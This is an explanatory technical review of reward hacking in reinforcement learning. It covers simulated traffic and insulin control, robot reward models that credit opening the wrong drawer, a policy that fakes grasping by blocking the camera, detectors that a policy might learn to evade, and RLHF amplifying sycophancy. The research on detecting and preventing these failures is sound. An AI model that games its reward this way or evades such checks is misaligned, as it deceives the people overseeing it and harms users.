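A hypothetical example with ten cars shows the effect. Eight cars are on the motorway and two are on the ramp, where the controlled car is in front. Each has 1,200 metres to go. If the controlled car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the eight motorway cars travel at 30 metres per second and the two ramp cars stand still. New cars replace those that leave the motorway, so the mean speed stays constant in each case. The travel times below are for the original ten cars.

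| | Controlled car merges | Controlled car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 20 m/s | 24 m/s |
| Mean travel time, after 5 minutes | 60 s | 92 s |
| Mean travel time, after 10 minutes | 60 s | 152 s |

A stopped car can lower the mean speed only by its own contribution, but its travel time grows for as long as it waits. The penalty for delaying any one driver is therefore limited under the proxy but not under the true reward. Even the true reward reflects the blockage only if the run is long enough. If each run ended after 140 seconds, the mean travel time would be 60 seconds in both columns.

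Whether the reward favours stopping also depends on the mix of traffic. With six cars on the motorway and four on the ramp, stopping would give a mean speed of only 18 metres per second, so the policy would do better by merging. A designer who tested the reward only with a busy ramp would miss the fault. Scoring both behaviours by hand, as Knox and colleagues did for driving rewards, would expose it, but only if someone thought of a car that stops on the ramp.

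*Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the average speed of all vehicles as the reward for a controlled car on a closed track with two loops. A parked car there holds up everyone behind it, so stopping would lower the score. The same reward can be harmful on a different road layout, even if it is reasonable on this one.

### Which insulin reward is the true one?

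The insulin simulator models a patient with type 1 diabetes, who needs injected insulin to keep blood sugar down. Every five minutes, the policy receives the doses and noisy glucose readings from the past four hours and chooses the next dose. The proxy reward is a medical risk score for dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin.

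Larger policies reduced the risk more than smaller ones, but they used more insulin and cost more overall. At these prices, one emergency visit costs the same as 4,219 units of insulin. A policy that gave 4 extra units a day would add $467 a year in insulin costs, so it would have to prevent about one visit every three years to break even.

Pan and colleagues defend the choice of cost on the grounds that a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest plan to the safest one. That may be so, but the price of an emergency visit leaves out suffering and lasting injury, and their own summary of the tasks gives the objective as minimising health risk. The experiment shows a conflict between two incomplete rewards more clearly than it shows a policy failing its patient. Excluding it would leave four failures out of eight, all of them sudden.

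Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same simulator in *Correlated Proxies* but reversed the roles of health and cost. Their true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and their proxy prioritizes the price of insulin. Training on that proxy produced a policy that scored about eight times worse on health risk than the controller it started from. Both teams describe their result as reward hacking, but the patient's health suffers only in Laidlaw and colleagues' version.

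### Agreement on ordinary behaviour

A proxy can agree with the true reward in everyday use and fail once training exploits it. In the motorway example, if all the cars travel at the same speed, trips take 75 seconds at 16 metres per second, 60 at 20 and 50 at 24. In ordinary traffic, then, higher mean speeds go with shorter trips. When the ramp is blocked, the mean speed is also 24 metres per second, but after five minutes the mean travel time is 92 seconds and rising. Training can lead to blocking the ramp because it searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that ordinary drivers never show.

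Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 rollouts, for both barely trained and trained policies. Reward hacking occurred even where the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was negative only in the merge task with mean speed as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between mean speed and commute time, but they measured it step by step on a policy that imitates human drivers. The measured correlation depends on which policy generates the data.

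Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how good a proxy must be to rule out such failures altogether. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. With J for expected return, that means there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, but hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 both on the proxy and for the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in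 ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 for the owner.

Their main theorem extends this to any system with finitely many states and actions. If policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards scores all policies the same. Under each reward, a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other.

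Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out reward hacking, because small changes among them can still raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. With a finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, because the list can omit policies that would make the proxy hackable.

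By this standard, nearly any practical proxy is hackable, probably including the four that Pan and colleagues counted as harmless. The definition is this strict because it counts every misranked pair of policies, even if the difference is small or training would never find the pair. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. They recommend limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

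### Staying close to a policy that works

Laidlaw and colleagues turned that kind of limit into a training method. They start from a base policy, an existing way of controlling the system that gives acceptable results, such as an imitation of human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward only in situations that arise under the base policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

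If the correlation is r, they prove that

(gain in true reward) / σ ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in proxy reward) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The gains are relative to the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. For each state-action pair, the difference between the two policies' shares of time is squared and divided by the base policy's share, and χ² is the sum of these values. The division gives more weight to differences in pairs that are rare under the base policy.

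Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy spends 20 percent of its time in a situation where the base policy spends 10 percent. Then χ² is 0.1²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9 = 0.11, and √((1 − r²)χ²) is 0.2. If the proxy reward rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least (0.3 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. Now suppose the new policy keeps a car stopped on the ramp 90 percent of the time, and the base policy does so 0.01 percent of the time. The square root is then 54, so the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward rises by more than 54 standard deviations.

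The training method subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy return. Calculating χ² exactly is impractical in a large system, so the method estimates it from the output of a second network trained to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

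| Policy | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on unusual actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on unusual states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

In traffic, penalising unusual actions worked nearly as well as penalising unusual states and actions together. In insulin dosing, penalising actions alone failed to improve on the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the actions, but over many steps it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty that also covers unusual states detects this change.

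The results are impressive, but each penalty figure comes from whichever of several strengths scored best on the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. A poorly chosen strength can do much worse. In traffic, a quarter of the best strength gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. In insulin dosing, five times the best strength gave −113.3, well below the base policy. The penalty can also hold back a controller that does better by behaving differently from the base policy.

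### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could flag harmful policies without access to the true reward. Each detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results. It runs the unknown policy and measures, at regular intervals, how differently the two would act in the same situation. The anomaly score is the average or range of these differences. To check the detectors, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic by their true reward, and the team left out unclear cases.

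The percentages below give the chance that a problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50 percent.

| Task and error in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81% | 76% |
| Merge, too narrow a scope | 16 (9) | 75% | 57% |
| Merge, mean speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 55% | 71% |
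| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 89% | 74% |
| COVID-19, no political cost | 13 (6) | 60% | 88% |

Neither detector worked well on every task, and a third one, which averaged a different measure of distance, did worse than guessing on COVID-19. On the merge where larger policies stop the car, the detector based on the average difference was barely better than chance. An operator with a new policy would not know which score to trust. The samples are also small. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones make only 21 pairs, so a single pair shifts the result by almost 5 points.

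All the detectors compare actions, so they could miss the kind of slow drift that Laidlaw and colleagues found in insulin dosing. Pan and colleagues add that a detector used in training would have to withstand a policy that learns to evade it.

### Traffic smoothing on a real motorway

In a simulator, researchers know the true reward because they wrote it. Simulated drivers behind a stopped car follow a formula and wait indefinitely, while real drivers would honk or call for help. These experiments can show what training does with a given proxy and true reward, but not how often engineers choose such a pair or whether blocking a ramp would work on a real road.

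Engineers working on real traffic have had to deal with a similar loophole. In November 2022, a group of universities tested an experimental cruise control in 100 Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes it as the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. On a crowded road, small changes in speed can grow into stop-and-go waves that waste fuel. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb some of the braking ahead of it.

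Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the full reward for a controller that they developed for this motorway:

r = −0.06 · E − 0.02 · a² − 0.6 · [gap outside limits] − 0.005 · gap / speed

E is the average energy use of the controlled car and 24 simulated cars behind it, and a is the controlled car's acceleration. The bracket equals 1 when the gap to the car ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. Lichtlé and colleagues added the penalties on the gap because a car could otherwise minimise energy and acceleration by stopping.

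Those penalties don't always apply to a parked car. The last term applies only above 1 metre per second, and a stopped car can stay within the gap limits until the car ahead is 120 metres away. Beyond that distance, a fixed rule outside the reward overrides the policy and makes the car accelerate.

*Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, a page from the CIRCLES project, which ran the road test, lists two objectives: saving fuel and raising throughput (the flow of vehicles) at bottlenecks. Lichtlé and colleagues' reward has no term for throughput, and the gap penalties are its only proxy. In their simulations, which included lane changes, the policy controlled 4 percent of the cars. Average miles per gallon rose by 6 to 15 percent across six recorded traffic patterns. On the pattern with the largest saving, throughput fell by 5 percent. Allowing larger gaps saved more fuel but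 usually reduced throughput further.

Before the road test, the team compared candidate controllers in simulation on fuel, throughput and speed. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that a controller designed for low speeds cut fuel use per mile by 25 percent in free-flowing traffic, which would have looked like a success on fuel alone, but it also drove 28 percent slower.

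The version for the road combined this controller with one for high speeds. In free-flowing traffic, its fuel use and speed stayed within half a percent of the simulated human drivers'. In stop-and-go traffic, it cut fuel use per mile by 17 to 23 percent, depending on which planning system supplied its target speeds, and lowered the average speed by 2 percent.

All these savings are simulated. In an earlier trial with four controlled cars on the same motorway, the team estimated the effect on energy use by replaying the recorded drives in a simulator. Measuring the saving on the road is harder because nobody can run the same traffic both with and without the controlled cars.

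## Robot arms trained on camera-based reward models

Outside a simulator, usually only camera images show how well a robot arm is doing its task, and nobody has a formula that turns images into a score for folding a shirt. Engineers can instead train a reward model, a network that computes the reward. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained such models on people's choices between short video clips of simulated robots. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people comparing the clips saw only the camera's view, so the reward model rewarded this behavior as if it were a grasp.

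### Scoring a video against an instruction

Collecting human judgements for every new task is slow. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), the usual alternative on real robots is a complex, brittle formula that people tune by trial and error. Newer reward models start from a vision-language model and learn to score a video of the robot against a plain-language instruction, such as "open the middle drawer". The same model can then serve many tasks and kinds of robot.

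Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward to score a whole rollout from 1 to 5 for progress on the task. Most robot datasets consist largely of successes, so the team made failure examples from successful videos. They either replaced a video's instruction with one the robot had not carried out or cut the video off before the robot had finished.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model of the same name, trained on more than a million videos. The model estimates progress at each frame and the probability that the robot has completed the task. Given two videos, it also predicts which one fulfils the instruction better. For a successful demonstration, the progress target rises evenly from 0 to 1, so a frame halfway through has a target of 0.5. Failures have no obvious target because progress can go up and down, but they can still be used in comparisons, which only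 require knowing that the success was better. The training data also included videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the correct progress was zero, and videos that ran partly backwards.

Liang and colleagues used Robometer's scores to improve an existing policy on a real arm, and its success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes. With RoboReward's scores, it reached 55 percent. They attribute the difference to RoboReward's tendency to give the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake.

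A vision-language model with no training in scoring robots can do much worse. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), one such model judged whether a robot had finished a nut-assembly task. The scores it gave rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

### Opening the wrong drawer

A success rate of zero is hard to overlook. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, describe a failure that is easier to miss, because the robot becomes better at its task at the same time. (The critic in the title is the reward model, not the network that estimates value.)

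In the drawer task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it is already partly open. A rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm fails the task but pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further. The researchers read these outcomes from the simulator's state, which the reward models never receive.

The policy is a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of movements. It first learned from demonstrations. Each training run then used 5,040 practice rollouts, with Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the reward. The control runs differed only in the reward, which was the fraction of the required 54 millimetres that the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the change in each outcome over 512 test rollouts per policy, from starting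 rates of 17.2 percent for successes and 14.1 percent for wrong-object failures.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success (points) | Wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8-billion-parameter version | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. Three more runs with Robometer and three more with the completion signal gave similar results. Over all eight pairs, the wrong-object failure rate was 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with the control, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 12. Since the policy, task and training method were the same, the reward must have caused the difference. The wrong-object rate leaves out rollouts in which the arm opened both drawers. When every rollout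 in which the arm opened the upper drawer is counted, the increase was 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the control.

Luo and colleagues then ran the starting policy and three policies from each reward on a real arm, without further training.

| Policy on the real arm | Trials | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 120 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 120 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
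| Trained on the completion signal | 120 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap between the two trained groups is uncertain, with an interval from about 4 to 25 points, but every Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer more often than any control policy did.

Whether this is reward hacking depends on how much worse it is to open the wrong drawer than to do nothing. If it is no worse, the true reward rose along with the proxy, but by less than it could have. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a wrong drawer loses c points. In simulation, Robometer training changed the average true reward by 0.102 − 0.109c, which is negative once c exceeds 0.94. On the real arm, the threshold was only 0.42. The appropriate penalty may be lower than that for a wrong drawer in a kitchen, but it could be far higher for a wrong valve in a laboratory.

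### How both usual checks passed

Engineers usually trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and the policy's success rate rises during training. Here the success rate rose. The standard measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 against all failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures.

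The first number is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the 512 rollouts, 88 were successes, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, in which the arm mostly achieved little. Wrong-object failures therefore made up 72/424, or 17 percent, of all failures, and

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

where 0.914 is the AUROC against the other failures. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the total would still have been 0.76.

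Luo and colleagues used Robometer to rescore stored videos with the instruction "pick up the cup". Nearly all the scores fell to about 0.01, so Robometer does respond to the type of task. But with the instruction "open the top drawer", it gave higher scores to videos of the arm opening the middle drawer (0.75) than to videos of it opening the top one (0.60). RoboReward also scored the middle-drawer videos higher. Both models detected that the arm was opening a drawer but did not identify which drawer the instruction meant.

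*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) studies the general problem. According to Luo and colleagues, it shows that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best achievable true reward. For example, a reward model might be right on 99 percent of the test videos and give 1 instead of 0 on the rest. Its average error would be just 0.01, but a policy that learned to produce only the misjudged kind of rollout would receive a reward of 1 every time when the true reward was 0.

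Studies differ on how well a reward model's accuracy on stored videos predicts the outcome of training. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between this accuracy and the success of policies trained on the reward model, in three simulated tasks. They included partly trained reward models, which would be easy to tell from finished ones. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared 15 combinations of reward model and task on a real arm and found correlations of 0.40 for ranking rollouts and 0.24 for detecting success, neither statistically significant. The scores on stored videos identified the one badly broken reward but could not reliably rank the rest. Both studies measured success rates, which would not have revealed the problem with the drawers.

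### The tilt rule

A short derivation shows which outcomes training will make more common. Suppose the starting policy produces rollout i with probability qᵢ, and its reward is rᵢ. Training looks for new probabilities pᵢ that raise the average reward without moving too far from the old ones, so it maximises

Σ pᵢ rᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new policy differs from the old one. It plays the same role as the χ² in Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and a large β keeps the policy close to where it started. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ has to equal the same constant at the maximum:

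rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) − β = constant

Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = qᵢ · e^(rᵢ/β) / M

where M is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's rollouts. Training tilts the old probabilities towards high rewards. Adding up all the rollouts with the same outcome c, such as a success or a wrong drawer, gives

new share of c = old share of c × M_c / M

where M_c is the same average over rollouts with outcome c only. If β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so

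M_c / M ≈ 1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all rollouts) / β

Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean, whether or not it scores higher than a success.

In the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all rollouts. These figures imply a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures. The following shares assume that every rollout scored the mean for its outcome and that β is 1.

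| Outcome | Mean score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 23% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 18% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 58% |

The other failures become less frequent, and both higher-scoring outcomes become about a third more frequent. Luo and colleagues did the calculation with all 512 individual scores and chose β to match the measured rise in reward. The calculation predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the eight Robometer runs averaged increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points. The fit is rough because the formula can only reweight behaviour that the starting policy already shows, while real training also produces new behaviour, and because the training method limited the size of each update instead of subtracting the KL penalty.

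Strong optimisation can have a different effect because the highest scores start to matter more than the mean. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain this for language models in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, using two groups of answers. Suppose that answers in one group always score 1, while answers in the other score 3 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 0.3. When β is 2, the average of e^(r/β) is 1.65 for the first group and 1.35 for the second, so the first group gains on the second. When β is 1, which means stronger optimisation, the averages are 2.72 and 2.91, so the second group gains on the first.

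The same reversal occurred with the drawers. In separate experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise. In two runs, it settled on the highest-scoring patterns. In one of these runs, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In the other, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53. An engineer tracking the success rate would have seen a warning in these two runs, but not in the main experiment.

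### Stacking cubes and the question of what competes

In the second task, the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, is nearby. The starting policy mostly picks a cube by its position, regardless of colour. If training strengthens its preference for one position, the arm stacks the cube in that position more often, in place of the other cube. The tilt rule therefore has to compare wrong stacks with correct stacks rather than with all other rollouts.

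Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the arm had stacked. With the near-red decoy in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase, and in three Robometer runs they rose from 20 to 69 percent. Training on the simulator's success signal instead eliminated wrong stacks. When the cubes swapped places, wrong stacks scored 0.52 on average and correct ones 0.73, and three Robometer runs ended with no wrong stacks.

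The swapped arrangement also shows how the rule can mislead. Its overall mean was 0.34, so a comparison with all rollouts would have predicted an increase in wrong stacks. Applying the rule requires knowing how the starting policy chooses between objects, which Luo and colleagues worked out from several hundred rollouts.

### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's rollouts, so engineers can apply it before they train anything:

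1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts in the studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and on real hardware a person can label the rollouts by watching the videos. The table shows the results of the check. Its comparison column gives the mean over all rollouts for the drawer task and over correct stacks for the stacking task. Re-rendering is a repair explained below.

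| Task and reward | Wrong object | Comparison | Prediction | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% → 16% |
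| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys in second position | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered, near-red decoy in second position | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% → 0% |

The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies. The rise from 14 to 16 percent with re-rendering was no larger than under the completion signal. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training and the other two, for Robometer on the two drawer layouts, afterwards. The record is impressive but narrow, since the nine studies cover only two tasks and eight of them use Robometer in some form. The check tests only for failures that someone has thought to label, and it can't score behaviour that first appears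 during training.

Only the drawer task has results from real hardware, and even for that task, all the training took place in simulation. But the check shows the same warning sign on real video. In the starting policy's 120 trials on the arm, Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for wrong drawers, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall.

### Putting the other objects back

Training the policy more gently does not prevent wrong-object failures, so the reward itself has to change. On the second drawer layout, these failures had already risen by 0.7 points a quarter of the way through training, and the increase grew to 3.8 points by the end as the policy moved further from its starting point.

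Luo and colleagues use the simulator to fix this problem. After each rollout, they copy the recorded states, return every object the instruction does not name to its original position, and render the video again for Robometer to score. If the arm wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new video shows that drawer where it began, so the arm gets no credit for moving it. The mean score for wrong drawers fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes stayed close to its old value, at 0.61.

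Three drawer policies trained on this reward did about as well as those trained on the completion signal. On the real arm, they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the original Robometer policies, and their success rate was about the same. In stacking, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and the wrong stacks disappeared. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Training with a simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, cut the drawer policy's successes from 88 to 25. In 85 of the original 88 successes, the policy had nudged another drawer.

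The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back and an instruction that makes clear which objects matter for the task. It also erases evidence of damage. If an arm opened the right drawer but knocked over a glass on the way, it would get the same score as an arm that left the glass standing, because the new frames would show the glass upright.

### Training on failures

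Where no simulator is available, the reward model has to judge failures better. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading reward models consistently gave too much credit for unsafe contact, poor execution and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task. They blame the shortage of failures in robot datasets, since developers often filter out or withhold failed attempts. They call for laboratories to release this data.

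Training on more failures may not be enough if they are the wrong kind. Robometer and RoboReward were both trained on videos with mismatched instructions, but both still gave reward when the robot acted on the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene, but they did not train a reward model on them.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared four sources of failure data for adapting Robometer: deliberate failures that a person guided the arm through, the policy's own rollouts, videos of people failing the tasks by hand, and simulated failures in a copy of the real scene. They then used each version to train a real arm on three tasks. Average success was 40 percent with the original Robometer and between 60 and 73 percent with the adapted versions. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best average, but the sources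 that took less effort to collect came close. The largest problem they corrected was in cup stacking, where some cups were already stacked at the start. The original Robometer scored this as about half the task, and training with its rewards cut success from 45 to 5 percent.

Adding more data sometimes made the reward model worse. With ten of the policy's own rollouts per task, it ranked test videos about as well as it did with five hand-guided failures. With twenty rollouts, it did worse than with no adaptation. The model also trained longer on larger datasets, so the researchers could not tell whether the extra data or the extra training caused the decline.

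### Withholding reward when the model is unsure

Other teams try to keep the reward model's mistakes from affecting the policy, rather than correct the model itself. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts one successful demonstration into short clips and gives each a progress value based on its position in the sequence. During training, a network finds the clip most similar to what the robot has just done. The robot earns 1 point if the match is close enough and the clip's progress value is higher than any the robot has reached before, and otherwise earns nothing. It therefore can't collect points by lingering in a useful position, as the machine in Marklund and colleagues' example did.

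After 90 practice rollouts on a real two-armed robot, policies trained this way folded clothes successfully in 25 of 30 attempts, compared with 9 for Robometer and 7 for a reward given only for complete success. Yang and colleagues also compared one failed folding attempt with one successful attempt, and the failed one received half as much reward as the successful one. Without the similarity threshold, it received almost twice as much as the successful one.

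*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates progress twice, once from the starting image and once from an image of the goal, and gives the result less weight when the two estimates disagree. The weight is e^(−αd²), where d is the difference between the estimates divided by their average and α sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.6 give d = 1, so with α = 1 the weight is 0.37. The method also uses potential-based shaping so that the extra reward does not change the best policy.

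Both methods assume that the model is less certain when it is wrong. That is plausible for a crumpled shirt or an unfamiliar scene, but a robot opening the upper drawer looks much like one opening the middle drawer. A model that cannot tell the drawers apart could match the video confidently, or produce two estimates that agree, and the method would then accept an incorrect reward. Yang and colleagues' main results count successes, so they do not show how often their policies acted on the wrong object.

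## State estimation in drone racing and in robots with faulty sensors

A machine with a correct reward and a well-trained policy can still crash if its estimate of its own position is wrong. Drone racing leaves little room for such errors because a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers two-thirds of a metre between images from a camera that takes 30 a second. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a quadcopter that raced three human champions through seven gates on an indoor track, using only the sensors and computer it carried.

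### From camera images to a position

Swift estimates its position mainly by visual-inertial odometry. Software tracks points across camera frames and combines their movement with accelerations and rotation rates from an inertial sensor to estimate position, velocity and orientation 100 times a second.

Odometry adds up small movements, so it also adds up their errors, and the estimate drifts from the true position. If the acceleration reading is wrong by a constant 0.1 metres per second squared and nothing corrects it, the position error is ½ · 0.1 · t², which is 5 centimetres after one second and 1.25 metres after five. Tracking points in the camera images slows this growth, but fast flight blurs the images and the software loses some of the points.

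The gates provide a second source of position information. A neural network finds their corners in the image, an algorithm calculates where the camera is relative to each gate, and a map of the track is used to convert the result into the drone's position. This measurement doesn't drift, but it arrives less often and is noisy.

Swift uses a Kalman filter to combine the two sources. The filter estimates the drift, and the software subtracts that estimate from the odometry. For a single number, the update is

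K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) · P

P is the variance of the prediction, R is the variance of the measurement, and the gain K is the fraction of the difference between the measurement and the prediction that goes into the new estimate.

Suppose the odometry puts the drone 12 metres along a straight, and the filter predicts a drift of 0.3 metres with a variance of 0.03. A gate sighting puts the drone at 11.5 metres, so the measured drift is 0.5 metres. The table shows how the filter updates its drift estimate when the gate is close and the measurement is precise, and when the gate is far away.

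| | Near gate | Distant gate |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement variance R | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Gain K | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| New drift estimate | 0.45 m | 0.35 m |
| Corrected position | 11.55 m | 11.65 m |
| New variance | 0.0075 | 0.0225 |

Between gate sightings, the filter carries the drift estimate forward and increases its variance, P. After a long stretch without a gate, P is large, so the filter gives the next sighting more weight. To set the measurement noise covariance, R, Swift's software recalculates the position from 20 slightly shifted versions of the detected corners and measures the spread of the results.

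### A reward for looking at the next gate

The estimate depends on where the camera points, and the policy controls that by tilting and turning the drone. Swift's reward therefore includes a term for keeping the next gate in view:

r = λ₁ · (d_before − d_now) + λ₂ · exp(λ₃ · δ⁴) + smoothness terms − crash penalty

The first term rewards progress, where d is the distance to the next gate. The second depends on δ, the angle between the camera's axis and the centre of that gate. If λ₃ is −10, an illustrative value, and δ is in radians, the drone gets 99 percent of the viewing reward at 10 degrees off centre, 47 percent at 30 degrees and 2 percent at 45. Small deviations barely reduce the reward, so the policy has some freedom to turn.

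The reward for pointing the camera at a gate is a shaping reward, because camera direction isn't itself a goal of racing. It isn't potential-based, and a drone that hovered in front of a gate would collect it at every step, so its weight has to stay small compared with the reward for progress. The term is useful because a simulator can supply the drone's exact position whichever way the camera faces. Looking away then doesn't hurt performance in training, but it makes the state estimate worse on the real drone.

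The policy still sometimes pointed the camera away from the next gate. The human pilots turned towards the next gate earlier than Swift did, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to fly some manoeuvres using inertial data and visual features other than the gate.

### Training on recorded errors

The team first trained Swift's policy in simulation, then flew it on the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in total. Motion capture, a very accurate tracking system that uses external cameras, supplied the drone's position. The team also recorded the position that the onboard odometry would have given. The estimation error was the difference between the two positions.

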